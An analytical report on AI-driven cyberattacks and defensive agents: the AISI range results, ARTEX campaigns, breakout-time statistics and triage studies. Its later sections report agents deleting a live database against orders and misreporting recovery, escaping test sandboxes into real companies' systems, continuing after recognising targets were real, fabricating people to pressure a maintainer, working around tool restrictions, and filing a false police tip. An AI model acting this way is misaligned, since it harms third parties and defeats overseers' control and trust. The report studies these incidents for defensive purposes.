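All three models tested on Zero Energy came out between July and November 2026, so OpenAI's models went from never solving it to always solving it within a few months. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence despite the small sample, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

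Several things made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network:

- **No response.** The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alerts or tried to remove the intruder.
- **Missing protections.** AISI switched off Credential Guard because it worked badly with the simulation, and the systems lacked any patches from September 2026 onwards. Credential Guard is on Hutchins's list of defences, so the test did not try everything he recommends.
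- **A head start.** A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.
- **A small network.** It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that most companies have accumulated. The lack of old systems may have made the models' job harder.
- **No safeguards.** AISI tested the models with their protections against misuse disabled. Someone using the public versions would have to get round these.

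AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve them. The NCSC, as quoted by KBY Technologies, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It was most concerned about organisations that do not meet standards such as Cyber Essentials.

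The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. Anyone can download them and run them privately, so their makers cannot keep the safeguards in place or cut off criminals who use them. AISI estimates that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, which would put them at this level by about May. That leaves organisations much less time to prepare than the two years in the NCSC's November warning about critical infrastructure.

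#### Skill and speed

Zero Energy is the best evidence so far of how well AI can attack, but it does not show that people are too slow to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A company that takes 50 minutes to get from an alert to containment could stop even that run before it finished, if an alert came early enough and somebody recognised its importance.

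The important figure is therefore the time between the first noticeable alert and the takeover, which Zero Energy did not measure. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. But if an agent worked for 15 hours and set off its first serious alert only in the last ten minutes, people would have very little time to respond.

The low cost of the attacks is more alarming than their duration. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage. At that price, an attacker could attack 100 similar networks at once for $16,800, without hiring anyone, in about the time it takes to attack one. An outside firm that monitors 100 small companies could face all of these attacks on the same night. Each might be slow enough for a person to stop, but the firm's analysts would have to investigate and contain them all. This supports the part of the machine-speed argument about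 volume.

### What attackers were doing by December 2026

In September, Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. This was still true on 3 November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, although the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so Martin's statement is now out of date as a description of attacks in general.

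It may still be right about the particular rise people expected. A flood of newly discovered flaws should lead to attacks on those flaws, at least against organisations slow to install the fixes. The NCSC instead saw attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key that an agent can now find in minutes. There is also no figure for the "marked rise" to compare with the number of patches. Some attackers may have given agents work they used to do themselves, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than attacks as a whole.

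Attackers may not rely on old weaknesses for long. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, describes how the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. The evaluators reported the flaws privately so that the makers could fix them, which an attacker would not do.

#### Tools built for testing defences

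Much of the recent activity involves frameworks that let a language model operate ordinary hacking tools. Developers built them for red teams, but criminals and state-sponsored groups have started using them too. Martin reports that ARTEX was attracting the most attention in November, and that the NCSC named five others. The agency said they search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts.

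These attacks are currently fairly easy to notice. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) lists signs such as sudden bursts of traffic, several new accounts created within seconds, and sometimes the word "artex" in the traffic. An attacker can easily remove the name, and the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be quieter. The statistics are also affected, because organisations are more likely to notice and report a clumsy automated attack than a careful manual one. Some of the rise may come from security teams learning what to look for. Better reporting probably doesn't explain all of it, though, since the FBI and the European Commission have independently described attacks of this kind.

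#### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission's case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge an attack's speed. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October. A spokesman called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign", and Politico reported that the EU's cyber security team had identified ARTEX. The incident reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Some of the Commission's digital tools were still offline when it confirmed the attack on 19 November, according to *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (Associated Press, 2026).

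The Commission caused some of this disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff generally and knew of no ransom demand. An advocate of machine-speed defence could argue that quicker, narrower containment might have spared the payroll system. Chismon could point out how much disruption a defensive action can cause, even when the attack is real. Deciding between them would require knowing how far the intruders had got when the first alert appeared and how long the Commission took to act, but it has disclosed neither.

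#### How much the agents do alone

In July, the NCSC had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real system. In a public notice on 5 December, the FBI went further than the NCSC had, warning of tools that automate every step from the first scan to the theft of data. These tools have been used in campaigns against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure since at least October. The FBI calls this a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks".

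The word "largely" allows for some human involvement, and the notice names no victims whose cases could show how often a person stepped in. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks the NCSC described gave intruders a foothold that either agents or people could use later. Defenders may have hours before the next step if a person takes over at that stage, but only minutes if an agent does.

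The FBI nevertheless reached a practical conclusion close to Haigh's. It wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, and have staff review the response afterwards. This conflicts with Chismon's statement that a person must weigh each action, but it is compatible with his five factors when the action is narrow and easy to undo. The FBI still asks for human approval of payments.

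#### Forecasts for 2028

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the NCSC judged AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. It also thought it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. These judgements deserve some weight because the agency has access to secret intelligence, but they are forecasts and cannot show that intrusions are already too fast for human defenders.

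The same review expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the environment and can monitor and change it. Chismon thinks AI will help attackers more, at least for now. Both can be right, because control of a network helps defenders only if they use it before the intruder has finished.

### How fast intrusions run

Most claims about speed are based on breakout time, and the best-known figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells products for detecting and stopping attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) measures it from an intruder's first access. The 29-minute average that Hutchins cites covers the criminal intrusions the company observed in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. The company describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, when it was about 48 minutes, so the time fell by 40%.

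The fall began before generative AI could have caused it. Earlier editions of CrowdStrike's annual report gave averages of 98 minutes for 2021 and 84 minutes for 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022. The average then fell to 62 minutes in 2023. Something else was already making criminals faster, perhaps better tools, more practice or a larger trade in stolen passwords. But the drop in 2025 was proportionally larger than in any of the previous three years, so AI may well have contributed.

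When announcing the report, CrowdStrike (2026) also said that AI-enabled attacks had risen by 89%. Without a starting number, it's hard to tell how common these attacks are. The total also depends on what the company counts as AI-enabled, which could range from using a chatbot to polish a phishing email to letting an agent run the intrusion. Even if AI-enabled attacks increased in the same year that attacks got faster, that doesn't show that AI caused the change in speed. CrowdStrike could provide much better evidence by publishing separate breakout times for AI-enabled intrusions and the rest.

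#### What the average leaves out

CrowdStrike benefits when customers believe attackers are fast, and it chooses which figures to put in its headlines. But it sees far more intrusions than most organisations, so its figures are still useful if treated with some care. The trend in breakout time is probably more reliable than the figure for any single year, provided the company has measured it in much the same way each year.

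An intruder who never reaches a second system has no breakout time, so the average leaves out those whom defenders stopped on the first machine and those who found what they wanted there. It also covers only criminals, whereas spies may move slowly on purpose. A few slow intruders can raise the average, so the typical intruder may be faster than it suggests.

The 27-second case shows that an intruder can move before anyone has read the alert, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. The fastest recorded time tends to fall as a company observes more intrusions, even if the typical intrusion gets no faster. The case is also weak evidence for using AI agents. If Hutchins is right about how long a language model takes to triage an alert, an agent might be too slow as well. A fixed rule that isolates the machine might be fast enough, and a network that kept the intruder from moving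 any further would not need such a fast response.

Besides preventing breakout, defenders have to stop intruders before they steal data. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access. If the first machine holds the payroll records, an intruder can do most of the damage without moving to another machine.

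YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that the NCSC's Dutch counterpart found in a laboratory test that the tool could take over an outdated server in 35 minutes, for €2. This is much quicker than any run on Zero Energy, presumably because the server was outdated and the task much smaller. It suggests that an agent's speed depends heavily on how well the target is maintained, which supports Hutchins. The 35 minutes is not directly comparable with CrowdStrike's 29, because it is the time taken to break in, whereas breakout time starts only once the intruder is inside.

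### What would settle the question

Suppose *w* is the time between the first useful alert and serious damage. Let *m* be the time that software needs to contain the intruder by itself, and *h* the time that the same response takes when a person has to approve it. Acting without approval changes the outcome only when

*m* < *w* < *h*.

If the payroll company's software needs two minutes to respond and its staff need 50, machine-speed defence helps only against an intruder who would do serious damage between two and 50 minutes after the alert. Even the software would be too slow for a faster intruder, and the staff could stop a slower one without it. An intruder who moves at CrowdStrike's average pace and sets off an alert after five minutes leaves 24 minutes before breakout, which is enough time for the software but not for the staff. If the company cut its human response time to 20 minutes,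 the staff could stop this intruder too. The answer therefore depends on the company and the time of day.

To estimate how common the in-between cases are, researchers would need to know *w* and what delayed the response for a large, representative set of intrusions, including failed ones. If well-staffed teams kept losing to intruders they had detected in time, mainly because approval came late, the advocates of machine speed would be right about the present as well as the future. If most victims had no useful alert, or had hours to act but did not, better detection and basic security would help more. Victims' logs often contain these times, but few organisations publish them.

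An experiment could provide an answer sooner. In April, AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It could run the same model against two copies of a defended network, one where defenders must approve every containment action and one where software can take a few reversible actions without approval. Both copies would need simulated employees doing ordinary work. Otherwise, isolating the wrong laptop wouldn't disrupt anyone's work, and the faster defence would look better than it is.

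## How well do AI agents do defensive work?

Chismon's argument about success signals implies that agents should do best at work they can check for themselves, such as finding flaws in code, and worst at work they can't, such as deciding that an intruder has gone. The evidence mostly fits this rough ranking, although some agents have done well at triage without a clear signal. Containment ranks last, and there is too little evidence to show how well agents would do it.

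### Finding flaws in government code

The British government tested frontier models on its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held weekly hackathons at which teams scanned code that departments had already published. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical weaknesses that could have let an attacker bypass a login, read private data or run commands remotely. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

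The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each code repository through six AI stages, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage read and challenged the previous stage's work, and in one case the agent downgraded a finding because there was a backup mechanism. A team member checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was really exposed and dealt with the false positives, rather than leaving the agents to decide what to escalate.

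Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had models follow up the results and look for ways to chain small flaws into an attack. A third department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Claude.

One critical flaw was in a repository behind a major digital service. The repository used GitHub Actions, which runs jobs automatically in response to events in the repository. Outsiders could comment on proposed changes, and one job copied text from a comment into a command and ran it. GitHub restricts what a stranger's proposed change can trigger, but a comment triggered this job, so the restriction did not apply. An attacker could have used the flaw to steal the job's access keys and perhaps approve changes to the service's code.

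Chismon's argument should apply least to this kind of work, yet people still made the final check. Although the code determines whether a flaw exists, whether it matters can depend on how a department runs the service and what other protections it has. Some of the 407 turned out to be weaknesses that departments already knew about and had covered in other ways.

The government doesn't give a false-positive rate, so the full cost of the findings is hard to estimate. Suppose a specialist paid £40 an hour takes half an hour to check each candidate. If half the candidates are real, checking enough of them to confirm 407 findings costs about £16,000. If one in ten is real, it costs about £81,000, and the token bill is small by comparison. The government warns that agents produce candidates far faster than people can validate them.

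The pilot also had no comparison group. A month of ordinary scanning, or of human testers reading the same code, would have found some flaws too. The government doesn't say how many of the findings were critical or previously unknown. The pilot is good evidence that agents with expert reviewers can cheaply find serious flaws in code that had already passed extensive checks. It is much weaker evidence that they work better than the alternatives, and it did not test agents without reviewers. A second phase will add more departments and models, and will include code that is not public.

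### Writing the fix

One of the pilot's lessons was that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Each finding still had to go through a department's normal process for ranking, reviewing and installing patches. The government thinks AI shows promise at writing patches but doesn't say how many the AI wrote or how many worked.

An agent can check a patch, but less conclusively than it can check a flaw. Suppose an overlong username crashes a login page. A patch that rejects every username of more than 20 characters stops the crash and passes any test that uses short names, but it also locks out staff with long ones. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, while a developer who knows how people use the login page may spot the problem in a minute. That is a good reason to have a person review patches even when an agent writes them well.

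Large software makers can produce fixes in bulk. In mid-October Whitehouse cited a report that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 flaws, as a sign of how much "mature vendors" and their customers were gaining from the correction now under way. But that figure measures Microsoft's output, and customers gain only once they install the patches.

### Deciding which alerts to close

An agent triaging security alerts gets no feedback when it wrongly closes one, whereas an agent looking for software bugs can see a program crash. Researchers therefore test triage agents by replaying recorded attacks in which they already know which alerts are real.

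Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, did this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They used 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording, of which 225 came from an attack. They gave each agent one alert and tools for searching the logs. The agent had to decide what to look up and then dismiss or escalate the alert. The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning and their own design, AIDA, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The table shows AIDA and three of the five.

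| Design | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then a decision | 91 | 5,075 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 122 | 28,002 |
| Decision, then self-made checking questions | 158 | 33,438 |
| AIDA | 7 | 33,942 |

The simplest of the five common designs did best but still missed 40% of the attack alerts. One reason was that agents treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Agents of the widely used "ReAct" type dismissed 98.6% of the real attacks when they found no related records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

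The self-checking results test Chismon's claim most directly. In two of the designs, the agent reviewed its own verdict before finishing. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In the first design, the agent made most of its changes without any new evidence. An agent that tests an exploit learns something from each attempt, but these agents were mostly reconsidering what they had already read.

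AIDA divides the work among several agents. The first gathers evidence and gives a verdict. A second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third decides, or sends the first back for more evidence. To close an alert, the agents need either positive evidence that it is harmless or a reasonably complete search. AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms. Each alert cost 11 cents and took about 13 seconds to process.

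The debate between agents probably explains less of this than the design suggests. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50, as many as the full team. The other two agents cut its false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens. The larger gain may come from telling the first agent to treat a search that returns nothing as a gap in the evidence, though the researchers did not test that separately. They also tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording.

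#### How hard the test was

The test was also easier than its 1,247 alerts suggest. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about failed web requests, and neither rule produced any innocent alerts in the sample. A script that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 220 attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that this would work, and on another network failed web requests may often be innocent. But the result is weak evidence of how well AIDA detects subtler attacks. It caught only one of the other five attack alerts, and one of the four it missed was a sign of someone gaining administrator rights, which is usually far more serious than a scan.

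AIDA did nearly as well on a second recording with a wider range of attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly flagged two of 317 harmless ones. That is reassuring, although both recordings come from the same family of datasets.

A company also needs to know how often AIDA's escalations would be right on its own network, where real attacks are likely to be rarer. In the main test, 18% of all alerts were real, as were about 95% of the alerts AIDA escalated. If its error rates stayed the same but only one alert in 100 were real, about 45% of its escalations would be right. At one in 1,000, about 8% would be. By the earlier calculation, 8% is high enough to justify isolating an ordinary laptop but far too low to justify changing the firewall.

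Newer models might avoid many of the mistakes that GPT-4.1 made in the five common designs. A better model doesn't have to be bigger. AIDA matched the score it got with GPT-4.1 on the subset when it used Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. It caught only 9% of the attacks with Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of about the same size.

Some of the evidence for triage agents is much weaker than this. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype that got perfect scores on a test of six invented alerts. The fixed rules it was compared with caught 75% of the attacks, so the agent must have done better on only one alert.

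### Analysts with and without an agent

Most teams will use an agent alongside their analysts, so trials with people are at least as useful as tests of agents alone. In the best trial here, a Microsoft researcher tested a Microsoft product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups and had them sort 25 suspicious emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without AI. The second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the same order but didn't know an agent was involved.

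The product normally closes emails it judges harmless, so Bono calculated what would happen if analysts reviewed only the rest. Analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. He attributes 83% of that gain to removing harmless emails from the queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The F1 score, which combines the share of malicious emails the analysts caught with the share of their flags that were correct, rose from 0.53 to 0.93.

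Those figures are for an agent that makes no mistakes. The agent made none on Bono's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were malicious. Microsoft's larger internal samples suggest that it catches about 80% of malicious emails and that about 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. At that accuracy, and with more of the emails malicious, the speed gain falls to about three times. Analysts also catch a smaller share of malicious emails with the agent (70%) than without it (79%), though the difference could easily be chance and shrinks to four percentage points after adjusting for experience. Bono concludes that the faster work does not reduce protection, but it would be safer to say that the trial was too small to rule out a modest reduction.

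Bono planted wrong verdicts to see how far analysts trusted the agent. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email, compared with 17% of those working without AI. He takes this as a reason to let the agent close such emails by itself, since people would mostly agree with it anyway. The result is at least as good a reason to have someone check a random sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

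False alarms bear on whether a person should approve every containment action. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed, and 48% of those who had no AI made the same mistake. The agent hardly swayed them, but their approval was still a weak safeguard. If the same held for isolating laptops, an analyst would approve about half of the mistaken requests. It may not hold, because Bono paid four times as much for catching a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one, which encourages people to flag things.

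A second randomised trial covered alerts that somebody had already escalated. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry non-profit, assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts with or without an agent made by Dropzone AI. Those with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Dropzone supported the project, though the alliance says the company did not influence the content.

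The accuracy figures are harder to trust. The press release gives improvements of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, or improvements of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures can't describe the same measure. Both show that analysts were more accurate with the agent, but a buyer should rely more on the time saved than on the accuracy gain.

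People with less training may also benefit. In the *ContextBuddy* (2025) user study, an assistant that suggests which background information to look at raised non-experts' accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time they took to validate an alert by 24%.

### Investigating and summarising an incident

An investigation can go wrong at many more points than a yes-or-no decision on an alert. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 incidents, and on a separate set of 135 alerts. The team, from Concordia University and Defence Research and Development Canada, took the incidents from platforms that train junior analysts. Agents had to use command-line tools to examine evidence such as captured network traffic, copies of a computer's memory and malicious files.

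The researchers rewrote many of the questions to avoid giving away the answer. For example, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" reveals that a scan took place, so they first asked whether there was any evidence of one. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much better than older ones, especially on the more complex tasks, but still had a lot of room for improvement. Both models are now well behind the best, so their scores probably underestimate what agents can do in December 2026.

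Real incidents are harder than the test in ways that a better model would not entirely fix. The test provides intact evidence, but in a real incident an intruder may have deleted the logs. The test also supplies the questions. In the payroll case, the analyst has to think of checking the mailbox for a new forwarding rule, and much of an analyst's skill lies in coming up with such questions.

Chismon's example of a safe first task is summarising threat intelligence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes building and using an AI assistant inside a working security operations centre, cites an experiment on summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. Incidents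 are harder to summarise than published threat reports, because the model has to work out what happened as well as what to include. The result supports Chismon's choice of task only if an analyst reads the summary critically, as he seems to intend.

### Containing attacks in simulated networks

Much of the research on agents that stop attacks from spreading uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. CSET's study of autonomous cyber defence focused on this approach. These agents, which are not usually language models, learn from many simulated attacks when to isolate a machine, restore it or leave it alone.

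A simulation can supply the missing success signal because it tracks where the intruder is. Suppose the designers deduct ten points for every minute that an intruder controls a machine, and one point for every minute that the agent keeps a machine offline. The agent will learn to isolate a machine whenever the chance of an intruder is above 10%. If the designers raise the offline penalty to five points a minute, the agent will wait until the chance is above 50%. The agent learns the trade-off that people set, so somebody at the company still has to decide how many minutes of lost work to accept to prevent one minute of intrusion.

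Nobody can give these rewards on a real network, because nobody knows for certain which machines the intruder controls. An agent therefore has to rely on what it learned in the simulator, and it may do badly if the real network behaves differently.

Under Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash helped develop agents that choose how to respond and recover once a system detects an attack. The agents learn to serve aims such as keeping systems available and completing a military mission. The consultancy's newsletter, Frazer-Nash (2025), announced that its four-year contract would end that March and listed user trials among the next steps. The planned trials suggest that the work had moved beyond the laboratory, but they don't show how well the agents perform. A company deciding whether to let an agent disconnect its servers would want to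 know how often such agents isolate the wrong machine and how they compare with a fixed rule.

### What security teams have handed over

Surveys cover how security teams feel more than what they let their agents do. Darktrace, which sells AI defence, surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Of these, 46% felt inadequately prepared for AI-driven threats, about the same as a year earlier and down from 60% in 2024. Respondents ranked insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven defences near the top of their list of obstacles, and budget near the bottom. The low ranking of budget doesn't fit well with Chismon's example of the security team that can't get money for a new server, though a survey by an AI vendor may attract people already interested in buying AI. None of these figures measures how many teams let an agent close an alert or lock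 an account.

The SANS survey that Zeltser cited comes closer, since most of the organisations surveyed used generative AI for security tasks. But that use could be as simple as asking a chatbot to explain an error message.

Records of analysts' activity suggest that much early use was of this kind. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a field study at one organisation, where 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries in ten months, or about seven each per month. In nearly a third of the queries, analysts asked what a command meant, and only some of them kept using the model. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that the analysts used it to make sense of things rather than to make decisions. GPT-4 is old and was not working as an agent, so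 current use is probably heavier.

Products on sale already delegate some defensive work to agents. Microsoft's phishing agent closes reports without a person reading them. Dropzone says more than 200 organizations trust its agent, which it sells as handling routine triage autonomously. In November 2026 Microsoft released Perception, a system of agents that simulate attacks, investigate alerts and repair weaknesses. Darktrace, a Microsoft partner, reports that security teams set its limits and approve high-impact actions. Suppliers therefore seem to set much the same limits as Chismon, letting agents sort and investigate freely but not make the most disruptive changes without approval.

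### The NCSC's research chapter

In October the NCSC added an AI chapter to its research problem book, a collection of questions it wants researchers to work on. Any connection to the "AI for Cyber Defence" agenda that Chismon had promised is unconfirmed. The timing fits, but the title is different, and the announcement, by two staff members named only as Paul J and Brad A, opens with what frontier AI makes possible for attackers as well as defenders.

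### Which tasks agents can do alone

A team can reasonably let agents search code, test suspected flaws in a sandbox, gather evidence about alerts and sort a queue without approving each step. Agents do these jobs well enough to save time, and a person or a test can catch their mistakes before they affect a live system.

Whether to let an agent close alerts is less clear. The case is fairly good for reported phishing emails, because analysts working alone miss about a fifth of the malicious ones. For alerts about servers and accounts, the best results come from tests on recordings dominated by one kind of attack, so a team should compare the agent's verdicts with its analysts' on its own alerts before letting the agent close any.

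The patches, incident reports and summaries that agents write still need a reviewer. Most may already be good, but the errors are easy to miss, and a developer or manager may act on them.

No trial comparable to Bono's has tested agents on containment and remediation in live networks, the tasks for which the machine-speed argument most needs evidence. Good triage scores are only a partial substitute, because they measure whether an agent can recognise an attack, not whether it can choose a response that does less harm than the intruder.

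## What goes wrong when agents act on live systems, and what limits the damage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike caused the largest outage from a security product when it sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its software for spotting attacks on individual computers. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that when it failed, the whole machine crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. No AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike's staff had prepared the update, and a bug in an ordinary checking program let it through.

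On Chismon's factors, the update's reach was about as bad as it could be, because CrowdStrike released it to customers around the world at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It was also hard to reverse, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A computer that crashes whenever it starts cannot download a correction, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Getting about 99% of them back online took ten days. A team rating such a change beforehand should ask how it would repair the machines that had already installed it, because withdrawing the file does not fix them.

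Agents have since caused smaller outages, though the best-known cases involve coding agents rather than defensive ones. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. The deletion affected only one app and was reversible, but Lemkin had to try the recovery himself to learn that it would work.

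In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs went down for 13 hours in one of the company's two Chinese regions. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said that any tool could have caused the same problem. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but a company deciding what to let an agent do also needs to consider permissions.

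### Agents that went beyond their task

Unlike those agents, some models undergoing security evaluations in the summer of 2026 reached real systems that people had not given them to work on. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test.

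OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems in six of them. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, the access was in fact open. The three incidents ended differently:

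- **Opus 4.7** took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, one of them at a security company. It had considered whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not.
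- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a worse case in the same month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

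Anthropic found trouble in about one run in 23,500, while nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five. Neither figure predicts what would happen in a security operations centre. Anthropic's covers many tasks and models, whereas AISI's comes from a single hard challenge with internet access deliberately left open, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The gap between the two rates suggests that how often an agent oversteps depends heavily on its task and access.

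Later experiments suggest that confusion about what was real does not fully explain this behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated copies of AISI's test. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. When Anthropic edited the record of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive action.

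#### How far this applies to defenders

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The evaluators had also switched off safeguards that come with the public versions. An agent that sorts alerts is therefore very different from the agents in these tests. The "red" agents planned for Cyber Shield are much more like them, because looking for weaknesses in real networks is nearly the same task.

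Agents have also behaved in some of these ways without being told to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the July incidents.

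On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was instructed to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It wrote that it might have information about the case and left the contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip ended up in spam. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, and the model did roughly what its instructions described, but a person would have known not to carry out the task on that page.

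### What each control is for

The NCSC published its interim advice on agents on 20 August, after the first of these disclosures. The Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is older. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) dates it to 1 May. Neither the advice nor the guidance is specifically about defensive agents, but their controls apply well to a security team, with a few complications.

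Deciding first how much autonomy an agent needs guards against giving it more power than its job requires. In the Amazon case, for example, the agent probably did not need permission to delete the service's environment in order to fix the service. The joint guidance adds that a company should prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. An agent allowed to investigate a sign-in, for instance, should not be able to decide on its own to disable the account.

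**Threat modelling** means working out in advance how an agent could misbehave or how somebody could misuse it. It addresses foreseeable failures that nobody has thought about. In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, a company gives a patching agent permission to write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the evidence. In another example, an agent that has to maximise uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts.

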